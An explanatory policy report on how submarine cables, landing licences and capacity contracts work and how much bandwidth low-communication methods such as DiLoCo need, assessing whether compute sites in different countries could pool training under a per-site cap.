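# Submarine cable registries, landing licences and cross-border AI training links

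## How a submarine cable works and who holds rights in it

A submarine cable is a bundle of glass fibres that carries data across the sea floor as pulses of light. Submarine cables carry an estimated 99 per cent of intercontinental internet traffic, according to the *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the cables that land in the United States. The research firm TeleGeography, which publishes a free map of the world's cables, tracks more than 600 active and planned cables. Over 1.5 million kilometres of cable were in service in early 2026, according to its *Submarine Cable Frequently Asked Questions*.

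These cables matter for AI policy because they could join computers that a law treats as separate. Suppose a law or treaty limits the AI computing power of any one compute site, meaning a location that holds AI chips, such as a data centre or campus. Could two sites in different countries, each within the limit, operate as a single site? Would anyone outside the companies involved see the link between them?

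A per-site cap limits the number of chips in one place. The reasoning is that training a large model takes a great many chips working on the same job, so limiting the chips at a site also limits the size of the job. Inspectors can also visit a site, look at the buildings, measure the electricity going in and, if the law lets them inside, count the chips. This assumes that chips in different places cannot do the work of chips in one place. Under a hypothetical cap of 100,000 chips, a company with 90,000 chips in each of two countries complies at both sites. If the two sites can train one model by exchanging updates over a network, which is called pooled training, the company has something closer to a single site of 180,000 chips. How close depends on how much data the sites must exchange and on what lies between them.

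### The path of a signal

A batch of updates sent from a data centre in one country to a data centre in another starts as electrical signals, which the chips and the switches connecting them use. Equipment at the edge of the first data centre turns the data into light and sends it towards the coast over land fibre, the ordinary long-distance cable of a national network. Along the way, the data reach the submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE), which converts between the electrical signals of the network on land and the optical signals of the submarine cable. The SLTE puts the data onto a beam of one precise colour, suited to a long crossing, which shares the fibre with beams of other colours.

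The submarine cable meets the network on land at the landing station, a building near the shore. From there, the fibre runs to a manhole at the beach. The FCC calls the stretch between the landing station and the manhole the dry segment, and everything from that manhole to the matching one on the far coast the wet segment. Crews bury the cable near the shore to protect it. In deep water, it lies directly on the bottom and is about as thick as a garden hose, with fibres roughly the diameter of a human hair.

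Glass absorbs a little of the light in every kilometre, and across an ocean the loss would leave nothing to detect at the far end. Amplifiers inside the cable, also called repeaters, compensate by strengthening the light of many colours at once, without decoding it. Such devices are older than optical fibre, and CircleID (2020) describes in-line amplifiers that let signals travel further in the copper cables of the last century. On the far shore the path runs in reverse, from beach manhole to landing station, SLTE, land fibre and data centre. In normal operation, nothing between the two SLTEs turns the light back into data, so anyone who wants to know what kind of traffic a cable carries has to look at the SLTE or further inland.

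Each fibre carries traffic in one direction, and two fibres, one for each direction, make a fibre pair. Companies usually divide a cable's capacity by fibre pair. Pooled training needs both directions because each site sends and receives updates.

### Design, lit and used capacity

A wavelength is one colour of light on a fibre, carrying its own data channel. Companies often sell or lease wavelengths separately. The capacity of a cable follows from three numbers:

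fibre pairs × wavelengths per pair × data rate per wavelength = capacity

A hypothetical cable has 16 fibre pairs, each carrying 60 wavelengths at 400 gigabits per second. Each pair would carry 60 × 400 gigabits, or 24 terabits, per second, and all 16 together would carry 384 terabits per second in each direction. TeleGeography gives 224 terabits per second for MAREA, a real cable across the Atlantic. One wavelength on the hypothetical cable is only one of 960 channels, about 0.1 per cent of the total, but would still carry 50 gigabytes per second.

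Two of the three numbers depend on equipment on land. Burdette (2025), in *What's the Difference Between Lit Capacity and Potential Capacity?*, notes that owners of cables from the early 2000s raised their capacity by changing only the terminal equipment. If better SLTE brought each wavelength of the invented cable to 500 gigabits per second, and each pair still carried 60 wavelengths, the total would rise to 480 terabits per second with no work at sea.

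The capacity figure in a press release is nearly always design capacity, which the *Submarine Cable Almanac*, a trade directory, defines as the maximum available on a system. Burdette, an analyst at TeleGeography, prefers the term potential capacity and calculates it as if every fibre pair carried the maximum number of wavelengths at the highest possible rate. Few owners install enough equipment to reach that maximum at the start. They buy submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE) as demand grows, and lit capacity is the part of the total that this equipment has made ready for traffic. Adding lit capacity can take several months, because someone has to order and install the equipment at both ends.

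Used capacity is the traffic a cable is carrying. Sources sometimes confuse it with lit capacity. TeleGeography's FAQ describes lit capacity as the amount "actually running over a cable", whereas Burdette also counts capacity that is ready but idle as lit. SubTel Forum's *Submarine Cable Capacity, Ownership and Economics* distinguishes the two and lists a third quantity, activated capacity, between them.

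The gaps can be wide. *Lit Capacity*, a trade article with transatlantic figures up to 2020, reports that on average 18 per cent of capacity on major routes had been lit since 2015, partly so that cables could take over traffic when another cable failed. On the invented cable, 18 per cent is about 69 terabits per second, and ordinary afternoon traffic might be half that. Burdette points out that a new cable that is only 5 per cent lit can still offer ten times the lit capacity of an old one at 100 per cent.

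A company that already leases a lit wavelength between two sites could start a pooled training run across them without changing the cable's design capacity or lit capacity; only used capacity would change. If the company needed new wavelengths, lit capacity would rise, but it rises all the time for commercial reasons.

### Who holds rights in a cable

A cable may have one owner or several. In a consortium, several companies finance and own a cable jointly under a contract that divides its capacity. Telecom carriers traditionally built cables this way. In the late 1990s, according to TeleGeography, entrepreneurs began to build private cables and sell the capacity, and both models are still in use. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are now major investors. In many recent systems, each owner has its own fibre pairs and chooses its own SLTE for them, so companies that own a cable jointly may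 still run their transmission separately.

A cable's owners can grant others the use of it without selling it. The FCC's draft order *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (June 2026) describes two main contracts for this. An indefeasible right of use (IRU) is a long-term right to fibre or capacity that someone else owns, typically for 10 to 20 years. A lease typically runs for one to five years. Either can cover lit capacity, where the seller runs the transmission equipment and the buyer gets a working channel, or dark fibre, which comes without that equipment. A dark-fibre customer installs its own submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE), lights the fibre and routes its own traffic. Under a dark-fibre IRU, it usually pays a large sum at the start and then contributes to maintenance and repair.

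Several parties can also hold rights in the same fibre. The holder of a dark-fibre IRU may resell some of the fibre or capacity. An owner may divide the wavelengths on a fibre pair among several customers, each of whom runs its own SLTE on its share, called a "virtual fiber pair". All of these parties, from the owner to the lessee of one wavelength, are capacity holders, meaning that each has a right to use a given part of the cable.

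A buyer of ordinary internet service has no such right. The provider decides which cables carry the data and may split the traffic over several, since most companies that use cables spread their capacity in case one breaks. TeleGeography cites an average of roughly 200 cable faults a year. If such a service were fast enough, two compute sites could exchange updates over it without either site's operator being named in any contract about a cable.

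Suppose four carriers build the invented cable and take four fibre pairs each. One carrier grants a network operator a 15-year IRU over a spare dark pair. The operator installs SLTE at both ends, lights the pair and leases one wavelength for three years to an AI company with a compute site in each country. The AI company then has a private channel of 400 gigabits per second between its sites, although it owns no part of the cable and has no contract with any of the cable's owners.

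A "cable owner" in a public list is one of the four carriers. TeleGeography's map, for example, lists the "owners of the system" but not IRU holders or lessees. A public list is more informative when a cloud or AI company owns the cable and fills it with its own traffic, because the listed owner is then also the user.

### Where the cable ends

In older systems the SLTE stood in the landing station, so the submarine signal ended near the beach. Many newer systems are open cables, whose owners can buy SLTE separately from the cable and put it elsewhere. The landing station may then hold only a device that adds or removes individual wavelengths, while the light continues over land fibre to SLTE in an inland data centre. The law firm Akin's *FCC Adopts New Submarine Cable Licensing Regime* (2026) describes these data centres as "much further inland" than the beach.

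This has led to disagreement over where a cable ends. Microsoft and a trade association of cable owners told the FCC that it could treat the cable as ending at the optical distribution frame, the panel where the submarine fibre connects to other equipment. The FCC chose the SLTE, wherever it is located, reasoning that only the SLTE converts the cable's signals into those of the network on land. In June 2026 the FCC adopted rules on who needs a licence for that equipment, but GAO, the US Congress's audit office, lists the relevant section among those whose effective date the FCC has delayed indefinitely.

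Operators can also manage SLTE from outside the building that houses it. In the leased-wavelength example, the network operator might keep its SLTE in a commercial data centre outside a large city in each country and run both sets from an office in a third country. Land fibre would connect the AI company's two sites to those data centres. A researcher who started from a public map would find only the two beaches where the cable lands and the names of four carriers.

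## How much bandwidth cross-border training needs

The AI company in the earlier example leases a private channel of 400 gigabits per second between compute sites in two countries. Whether that is enough to train one model across both sites depends mostly on how the company divides the work. A bad division would make training across an ocean unworkable at any bandwidth, but a good one, combined with some recent methods, might need only about 4 gigabits per second.

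### What counts as pooled training

Pooled training requires sites to exchange updates while it runs. A model is a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and an update is a list of the same length that gives a change to each parameter.

Companies also send AI data across borders for other reasons. A finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes. The leased channel would carry it in 40 seconds, and it needs to be sent only once, in one direction. Training data also travel one way, and a company can send them weeks in advance or ship them on disks. Users of a finished model send short requests and get fairly short answers back. An exchange of updates, by contrast, can be as large as the whole model. It goes in both directions and repeats throughout training, which may last months.

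Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks, falls in between. One site can run copies of the model and send the attempts to a second site, which trains the model on them and returns new parameters. Both sites contribute computing power to one model, but only the second produces updates. The calculations below cover the case in which both sites produce updates.

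Terms vary in the literature. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) proposes "distributed training" for runs on distant pools of chips under one central coordinator, as opposed to "decentralised" training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses "decentralized" for both a single company's linked gigawatt data centres and runs over the open internet, though it treats them separately. Here, "pooled training" covers all of these. A per-site cap mainly constrains large companies with several large sites, so training across one company's sites matters most here.

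### Dividing the work between sites

In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how wrong its predictions were and calculate a gradient. The gradient gives the direction and size of change that would reduce the error for every parameter. An optimiser then uses the gradient and some information kept from earlier steps to calculate new parameter values.

Under data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients once per step. Model parallelism splits the model itself across chips, because a large model does not fit on one. In tensor parallelism, the most demanding kind, several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer and must combine partial results several times per layer before any can continue. Pipeline parallelism, which is less demanding, gives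 each group of chips a run of consecutive layers, and each group passes its intermediate results to the next.

Meta's practice follows from these differences. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes training jobs that use more than 100,000 chips in several buildings. Meta keeps tensor parallelism inside one zone of a building, along with two other demanding kinds of parallelism, which split long texts and specialised parts of the model. It runs pipeline parallelism between zones and data parallelism between buildings. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for this work, also recommends data and pipeline parallelism for links between data centres and advises against the other kinds.

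Pipeline parallelism is an exception to the rule that model parallelism stays inside a site, and for some models it is a better choice for the long link than data parallelism. Li and colleagues tested a 17-billion-parameter model on 64 chips, with a link between clusters that had a sixteenth of the bandwidth inside them. Data parallelism over that link was about 28 per cent faster than pipeline parallelism. They then tested a 40-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which has many specialised blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. With 128 experts, pipeline parallelism was about 49 per cent faster. Data parallelism has to exchange updates for the parameters of every expert, whereas the intermediate results in a pipeline stay the same size however many experts there are.

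### The bandwidth formula

Suppose M sites each hold a copy of a model with N parameters. At the end of a training step, each site has its own gradient, and all the sites need the average. The chips inside a site can first add up their gradients over the fast local network, so only one combined list of N numbers has to leave the site. NVIDIA's software implements this as hierarchical all-reduce.

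A common way to average the lists is to arrange the sites in a ring. Each site cuts its list into M equal pieces and passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. After M − 1 such transfers, every site holds one piece of the finished sum. Another M − 1 transfers bring all the pieces to all the sites. Each transfer carries N/M numbers of b bits each, so the amount that each site sends is

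2(M − 1)/M × N × b bits per exchange

If a step takes s seconds and the sites exchange updates once every H steps (the synchronisation interval), the average rate in each direction is

2(M − 1)/M × N × b ÷ (H × s) bits per second

With two sites, the first factor is 1, and each site sends the equivalent of one full update. With eight, the factor is 1.75. It stays below 2 however many sites are added, so each site always needs less than twice the bandwidth it would need with two sites.

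Two sites training a trillion-parameter model in 10-second steps would each send 16 terabits per step, or 1.6 terabits per second, if they exchanged 16 bits per parameter after every step. That would fill four of the 960 wavelengths on the previous section's hypothetical cable. Compressing each number to 4 bits and exchanging updates only every 100 steps would cut the rate by a factor of 400, to 4 gigabits per second, or a hundredth of one wavelength. Over a 100-day run, each site would still send about 4.3 petabytes, equivalent to more than 2,000 copies of the finished model.

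*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to show how much a slow link can delay training. For a model of 100 billion parameters trained at three sites, with 32 bits per number, each exchange is about 533 gigabytes and takes 1.18 hours at 1 gigabit per second. If the sites exchange updates every 500 steps and a step takes one second, they train for about eight minutes and then wait for more than an hour.

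A link that carries exactly the average rate is sufficient only if data flow over it all the time. Suppose the two sites with the trillion-parameter model stop after 100 steps, exchange their 4 terabits and wait for the result. At 4 gigabits per second, they would wait 1,000 seconds after every 1,000 seconds of work, and the run would take twice as long. To cut the wait to 50 seconds, they would need 80 gigabits per second, which is 20 times the average. Overlap, meaning that the chips keep calculating while data are in transit, removes much of the need for this extra bandwidth. Even ordinary data parallelism has some overlap, because the chips can send the gradient of one layer while they are still calculating the gradients of others.

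The formula also ignores overhead. Every packet carries addresses and error checks, and the sender has to resend lost packets. A site that drops out and returns needs a fresh copy of the model and of the optimiser's memory, together about three times the size of the model. At 16 bits per number, sending both would take over three hours at 4 gigabits per second. N also has to include every expert in a mixture-of-experts model, even though only a few of them add to the length of a step, so such a model needs more bandwidth than a dense model that does the same amount of computation per step.

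### Latency

Bandwidth is how much data a link carries per second, and latency is how long the first bit takes to arrive. Adding wavelengths increases bandwidth but does not reduce latency. Light in glass fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 6,500-kilometre crossing takes at least 32.5 milliseconds one way and 65 for a round trip. Actual latency is higher because cables rarely run straight and equipment adds delays. NVIDIA measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, roughly twice the minimum for that distance.

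The effect of this delay depends on how often the chips have to wait for data from the other site. If two sites average their gradients once per 10-second step, a 65-millisecond round trip adds less than 1 per cent to each step, and with an exchange every 100 steps the delay is negligible. With tensor parallelism across the same ocean, a model with 100 layers and four exchanges per layer would need at least 400 one-way crossings, which take 13 seconds in total. The chips would have to wait that long for every portion of the batch, several times per step, and extra bandwidth would not shorten the delay.

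Latency can also waste bandwidth. Li and colleagues note that a sender that waits for each message to arrive before sending the next gets a throughput of at most the message size divided by the latency. Over 6,500 kilometres, 8-megabyte messages would yield about 2 gigabits per second however fast the link, while 2-gigabyte messages would yield close to 500. Data parallelism can have the same problem if software cuts the gradient into too many small pieces. In one of Meta's simulations, with data parallelism over 1,024 chips, a one-millisecond link delay dominated the communication time for that reason.

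Lost packets reduce throughput further. Meta's links between regions lose packets at more than 20 times the rate of links inside a building, and a common recovery method resends everything from the lost packet onwards. On a longer link, more data is in transit when the sender detects the loss, about 13 gigabytes at 1.6 terabits per second and a 65-millisecond round trip. All these problems have known engineering remedies, such as larger messages and larger buffers, but they explain why a cable's nominal speed is an upper limit on what a training run gets.

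### DiLoCo

The jump from 1.6 terabits to 4 gigabits per second in the worked example assumed that sites can train alone for 100 steps without harming the model. They cannot simply save up gradients and send them later, because after the first step the two copies of the model are no longer the same. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, offered a way to let the copies drift apart for a while and then bring them back together. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training, and most later work on low-communication training builds on it. One round goes as follows:

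1. All sites start from the same parameters. Each site trains its own copy for H steps on its own part of the data, with an ordinary "inner" optimiser.
2. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is its outer gradient.
3. The sites average their outer gradients. Only this exchange uses the long link.
4. A separate "outer" optimiser applies the average to the starting parameters, and all sites begin the next round from the result.

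Suppose one parameter starts a round at 1.00 and ends it at 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at the other. The outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, and their average is 0.08. Subtracting that from 1.00 gives 0.92, the mean of the two copies. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also adds momentum, which is part of the change from earlier rounds, and this gave much better models than plain averaging.

With eight workers, each a group of chips with its own copy of the model, DiLoCo matched fully synchronous training on a standard collection of web text with 500 times less communication. The models were small, with at most 400 million parameters according to Qi and colleagues. DiLoCo also left peak bandwidth demand high, because the sites send nothing for H steps and then send an entire update at once, and their chips sit idle during the transfer.

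In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) changed the exchange in three ways. They divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and sent each fragment on its own schedule. With two fragments and an interval of 100 steps, one is sent at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. They also let each site keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result a few steps later. Finally, they compressed each number in the outer gradient from 32 bits to 4. In the trillion-parameter example, 100 equal fragments would mean sending one 40-gigabit fragment every 10 seconds, a steady 4 gigabits per second. The link then needs a capacity close to the average rate in the formula.

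The longest test of Streaming DiLoCo trained a model of one billion parameters on 250 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Ordinary data parallelism exchanged 4,418 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11, and the two models ended with the same error. In the same paper's simulations of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo needed 1 to 5 gigabits per second, and data parallelism needed 100 to 300. But the largest model actually trained for the paper had 4 billion parameters, so the 100-billion-parameter result is an estimate of traffic that was not tested by training a model of that size.

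In those simulations, the bandwidth requirement barely rises with model size and can even fall. Larger models take longer per step, which gives each exchange more time to finish, and their computation grows faster than the number of parameters to exchange.

The components also depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that training models with 1.5 billion parameters using the overlap but not the fragments collapsed after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. Compression also has a limit. A Google team later tried stronger compression in a related method and found that 4 bits raised the error by 0.09 per cent, 2 bits by 32 per cent and 1 bit by 83 per cent. That rules out simple rounding below 4 bits, though more sophisticated schemes may compress further.

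### Decoupled DiLoCo

Both versions of DiLoCo still require the sites to keep pace with one another, so if one site has a power failure, all of them wait. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google, April 2026) presents a version that removes this requirement.

Each group of chips is a "learner" with its own copy of the model. It trains continuously at its own speed and reports how many steps it has done and how much data it has processed. A central synchroniser, the "syncer", holds the shared version of the model. When a fragment of the model is due to be synchronised, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners have reported (the quorum, which is one in most of the experiments). If there is time, it allows a short grace period for others to join. It then collects the fragment from the learners that are ready, gives more weight to those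 that have processed more data, applies the outer optimiser and sends the new fragment to every learner. Each learner overwrites its own version and continues training.

In a test with chips of different speeds, a quorum of one without the grace period cut the average score on image tasks from 37.6 to 25.7. With the grace period, the score recovered to 37.0 and no chips were idle.

Losing a learner does not stop the run, and a learner that returns can copy the current state from another learner. A company could therefore add a site for part of a run and then remove it. The syncer only stores and averages numbers, so it runs on ordinary processors and needs no AI chips.

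One comparison from the paper has circulated widely: eight data centres need 198 gigabits per second with ordinary data parallelism and 0.84 with Decoupled DiLoCo. Both numbers are in the paper, but they come from a simulation of a model with 5 billion parameters and a step time of one second. They are the bandwidths at which the chips would spend 95 per cent of their time computing, and the lower one also assumes compression to 4 bits. The same simulation covers other cases, all in gigabits per second:

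| Data centres, step time | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, one second | 113 | 1.9 | 0.49 |
| 2, five seconds | 23 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 8, one second | 198 | 3.3 | 0.84 |
| 8, five seconds | 40 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The formula gives a rough check on the two widely quoted figures. For eight sites, it gives 140 gigabits per second with data parallelism and about 1.5 with 4-bit Decoupled DiLoCo at the 24-step interval of the team's training runs. Both results are within a factor of two of the simulation. But the quoted 0.84 gigabits per second is a poor guide to frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. For a trillion parameters and 10-second steps, with the other settings unchanged, the formula gives about 29 gigabits per second for eight sites and 17 for two. These rates are 20 to 35 times the quoted figure, though still small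 for a submarine cable.

The paper reports results for up to 2.4 million chips, but these were simulated, and the team physically used on the order of a thousand. Software generated random failures for the simulated chips, and the real training run shrank its batches to match. With 1.2 million simulated chips that each fail once a year on average, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for data parallelism. This is evidence about coping with failures, not about training a model on a million real chips.

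The team tested model quality in real training runs, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. At that size, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 68.0 on text tasks, compared with 67.8 for data parallelism. On image tasks it scored 55.3 to data parallelism's 56.2, and at 5 billion parameters it trailed by about two points on images. The team describes the methods as equal, which seems fair for text and a little generous for images.

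### Runs over real distances

Decoupled DiLoCo also reports a test over a real long-distance network, in which eight learners in the United States trained a 12-billion-parameter model. Three were in the West, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. The run was about as fast as one with all learners in a single data centre, while data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The paper describes the comparison as somewhat contrived, because it used only the minimum bandwidth available and a company planning a large run would reserve more.

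In an experiment, NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. The two sites trained synchronously, without the long stretches of separate work that DiLoCo uses, and reached over 96 per cent of the speed of the same number of chips at one site. NVIDIA sells the hardware and wrote the software, so it had reason to choose favourable conditions, and its account does not give the bandwidth of the link. The result is still hard to dismiss, because the model is far larger than any in Google's papers, and the method does not change the mathematics of training, so there is no reason to expect a worse model.

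Meta has linked the most chips, though over shorter distances. Li and colleagues report that Meta has run 100,000-chip jobs across buildings since it trained Llama 4. About 11 per cent of the traffic passes between buildings, and 99 per cent of that arrives within 85 microseconds, which is consistent with buildings some ten kilometres apart. The evidence for longer distances comes from simulations and from a test network with spools of fibre up to 500 kilometres long. Meta's engineers expect limits on electricity supply to force the next generation of training jobs into separate regions, some more than 200 kilometres apart.

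WhiteFiber, a company that rents out AI computing, takes the opposite approach to DiLoCo by linking two data centres so that it can treat them as one cluster. According to Haim, in *Inside WhiteFiber’s long-distance scale-across deployment*, the sites are 83 kilometres apart and the link has a latency of 0.9 milliseconds. Its capacity is 136 terabits per second in each direction, more than a third of that of the whole invented cable. Haim reports speeds close to those of a single site, even for the kinds of parallelism that need the most communication, but he gives no number of chips and works for DriveNets, which supplied the network equipment. Nobody could do the same across an ocean, because the delay would be some 70 times longer even with unlimited fibre.

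DiLoCoX is the largest of the low-communication runs in this group. Qi and colleagues trained a 107-billion-parameter model over a network limited to 1 gigabit per second. They combined pipeline parallelism inside each cluster with heavier compression, and let each exchange run during the next round of local training. They report that training was 357 times as fast as with ordinary averaging over the same network, with negligible harm to the model. That figure overstates the practical gain, since nobody would choose ordinary averaging at 1 gigabit per second. The bandwidth limit also doesn't show how the method would perform over long distances.

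Nobody has yet demonstrated pooled training at the scale of most concern for a treaty. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a design study by the research institute Epoch AI, describes a 10-gigawatt run spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart and treats it as feasible. Epoch AI nonetheless expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they spread a run out this way. That forecast assumes developers are free to build such large sites. A per-site cap would rule them out and give developers a reason to spread out sooner.

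### The doubt about frontier models

The main objection to low-communication training is that researchers have tested it only on models well below the frontier. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) give this objection some support in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*. They trained a 550-million-parameter model with DiLoCo, then put it through the later stages that turn a raw model into a chatbot. It was somewhat worse than a conventionally trained model after the first stage and much worse after the later ones. On a four-option test of general knowledge, it finally scored 25 per cent, the same as guessing, while the conventional model scored 33 per cent. Switching back to conventional training for the later stages did not help. The researchers suspect that the copies of the model had drifted apart in ways that averaging hides and later training cannot repair.

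The Decoupled DiLoCo team replied in an appendix. It put 5-billion-parameter models from both methods through the same later training and found them comparable. The Decoupled DiLoCo model scored 35.4 on school mathematics against 23.8 for the conventional one, but 18.6 against 21.4 on a harder test of general knowledge. In the team's view, Acker and colleagues' model was already worse after the first stage, and later training does not close such gaps. This seems right. Acker and colleagues note that the gap in early training shrinks as models grow, although they suspect it remains noticeable. The team's finding of no general collapse is also better evidence than Acker and colleagues' finding of one, because its model was nearly ten times larger. The lower knowledge score still leaves the question open.

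Google's researchers also argue that the method improves with scale. In their tests, it caught up with or overtook conventional training as models and datasets grew. A 2-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo was slightly behind on text tasks after 26 billion tokens and slightly ahead after 1.3 trillion. But going from 9 billion parameters to a trillion is a more than 100-fold increase, and a trend seen in small models may not hold that far. DiLoCoX reduces that increase to about 10-fold, but with only a single result. Meta remains cautious and considers only methods that leave the results of training unchanged, because its engineers do not want a network problem to become a problem with the model.

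The doubt about these methods is less reassuring for a per-site cap than it sounds, because two or three very large sites are the easiest case for them. Quality started to slip only at around 16 learners. A company that distrusts these methods can also train in the ordinary way and pay for more bandwidth. For a trillion parameters and 10-second steps, the formula gives an average of 1.6 terabits per second, and perhaps several times that to allow for peaks. NVIDIA's run suggests that this approach works over 1,000 kilometres. An ocean crossing would roughly triple the delay, but the delay would still be a small part of a 10-second step. The constraint would then be the price and availability of capacity on particular routes, which the next section covers.

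As of October 2026, no public record appears to show a frontier training run that crossed a national border. Google has said it trained its first Gemini models at several sites, and OpenAI has confirmed it used several clusters for GPT-4.5, but neither statement indicates that part of a run took place abroad. The long-distance runs by NVIDIA and Google both stayed inside the United States. Smaller projects that train over the open internet may well have crossed borders, since volunteers can join from anywhere. One of them, Covenant-72B, produced a 72-billion-parameter model.

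## Which sea and land routes could carry the traffic

In September 2026 EXA Infrastructure, which builds cables and sells capacity on them, announced a transatlantic cable called EXA Meridian. It will run 6,552 kilometres from New Jersey to Brean in Somerset, England, almost exactly the length used in the latency example above. It will have 24 fibre pairs and a capacity of over 500 terabits per second, according to the press release *EXA Infrastructure to build new transatlantic cable EXA Meridian* (Baldock, 2026). Telecompaper's *Exa announces new transatlantic cable between New Jersey, Somerset* gives the last quarter of 2029 as the planned start of service.

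In the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model trained at two sites, exchanging updates after every step took 1.6 terabits per second, about 0.3 per cent of EXA Meridian's capacity. The low-communication version took 4 gigabits per second, or 0.0008 per cent. Companies buy capacity by the wavelength or fibre pair, so the table also gives shares of one Meridian pair, which will carry about 21 terabits per second, and what the same bandwidth would cost on an existing route.

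| Way of training | Rate in each direction | Share of EXA Meridian | Share of one fibre pair | London–New York lease, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-communication, sent evenly | 4 gigabits per second | 0.0008% | 0.02% | $5,500 |
| Low-communication, sent in bursts | 80 gigabits per second | 0.016% | 0.4% | $5,500 |
| Synchronous, average | 1.6 terabits per second | 0.3% | 8% | $88,000 |
| Synchronous, five times the average for peaks | 8 terabits per second | 1.6% | 38% | $440,000 |

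According to TeleGeography's *The State of the Network* (2026), a 100-gigabit wavelength between Johannesburg and London leased for a median of $32,272 a month at the end of 2024, 5.9 times the London–New York price. That implies a London–New York price of about $5,500 a month, excluding installation, the local connection at each end and a backup path. Both low-communication cases fit on one 100-gigabit wavelength.

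These sums are tiny next to the cost of the chips. On a conference panel covered in RCR Wireless News' *The big dig* (2026), Bevan Slattery, founder of the Australian cable company SUBCO, estimated that a gigawatt of AI requires about $10 billion in data centres and $30 billion in chips. Carrying the average synchronous exchange would cost about $1 million a year. Even if a shortage raised that price tenfold, it would be a very small expense for a company with that much hardware.

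### The long way across the Pacific

SUBCO's own cable, APX East, is a harder test because of its length. iTnews' *SUBCO reveals first Australia-US direct undersea cable to go live late 2028* reports that it will have 16 fibre pairs and run nonstop between Sydney and San Diego, with service planned for late 2028. The two cities are about 12,000 kilometres apart in a straight line, so a round trip takes at least 120 milliseconds. That is 1.2 per cent of a 10-second step, so even synchronous training would lose little to the delay.

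On most cables between Australia and the United States, the signal passes through equipment at a stop along the way. On the APX East cable, according to SUBCO (2026), the owner of a fibre pair needs submarine line terminal equipment only at the two ends. SUBCO plans branches to Hawaii and Fiji for 2029, but customers don't have to use them. A company could therefore link a site in Australia to one in California without installing equipment in a third country.

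### Capacity that is already spoken for

Customers can reserve much of a new cable's capacity before it is built. Firmus, an Australian company that rents out AI computing, is putting $300 million into APX East in return for up to 150 terabits per second over 25 years, according to ServerNews' *Firmus вложит $300 млн в «гиперкабель» SubCo APX East* (2026). If each fibre pair in APX East carried as much as one in Meridian, the whole cable would carry about 333 terabits per second, but APX East is nearly twice as long, and longer cables usually carry less. Firmus has therefore probably reserved about half the cable's capacity, or more. EXA also has commitments for Meridian from large cloud companies and AI computing firms, but it has not disclosed their names or terms, according to ServerNews' *EXA построит Meridian*.

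Companies that sell transatlantic capacity say it is running out. On a panel in January 2026, EXA's chief executive, Jim Fagan, predicted a "severe supply crunch" in late 2027 (RCR Wireless News, *Atlantic crossing*, 2026). By October, EXA was saying that capacity was running out well ahead of forecasts (Blackman, *This is the crunch*, 2026). EXA profits if customers believe this and commit early, so its forecasts need some independent support.

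On a panel with Fagan, Nigel Bayliff of Google, which builds cables for its own use, counted 21 cables across the Atlantic and said seven would retire "relatively soon". Fagan attributed the shortage to cloud companies, which used to put a quarter to a third of their capacity back on the market and now, by Fagan's account, keep all of it. RCR Wireless News' *Master and commander* (2026) reports Bayliff's reply that six fibre pairs on each of two new Google cables in the Pacific had gone to commercial buyers. Fagan's claim is therefore too sweeping, at least for the Pacific.

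*What to Know About Transport Networks in 2026* (Miller, 2025) reports a forecast of nearly 40 new cables worldwide in 2026, against about 15 in 2025. TeleGeography's analysts did not expect prices to collapse, because companies such as Google are building much of the new capacity for themselves. There was also no sign in prices yet of a general shortage. On the main routes TeleGeography tracks, the median price of a 100-gigabit wavelength fell by an average of 11 per cent a year between late 2021 and late 2024. Those figures end before the shortage EXA describes, so they can't be used to tell whether it is real.

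New cables will take years to relieve any shortage. Nico Roehrich of Meta said on the January panel that the standard time to build one had risen from 18 months to 48, and Slattery says a new route takes four or five years. SUBCO promises APX East less than three years after announcing it, but the design work may have started earlier. SJC-2, a cable in Asia, was due in late 2020 but did not enter service until July 2025, after trouble with permits in the South China Sea. SUBCO has since announced three more cables of 24 fibre pairs each, including one from Sydney to Japan via Guam, according to MarineLink's *SUBCO Announces Three New Subsea Cables* (2026).

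### Whether scarcity would limit training

Scarce cable capacity would not limit low-communication training. At 4 gigabits per second, a company could use IP transit, the ordinary wholesale service that connects a network to the rest of the internet, instead of a wavelength of its own. In the most competitive markets, TeleGeography found 10-gigabit connections in 2025 for as little as $0.07 per megabit per month, or $700 a month per connection. Each site would need one connection. Performance would be less predictable than on a private channel, but a method that exchanges updates every 100 steps can tolerate that.

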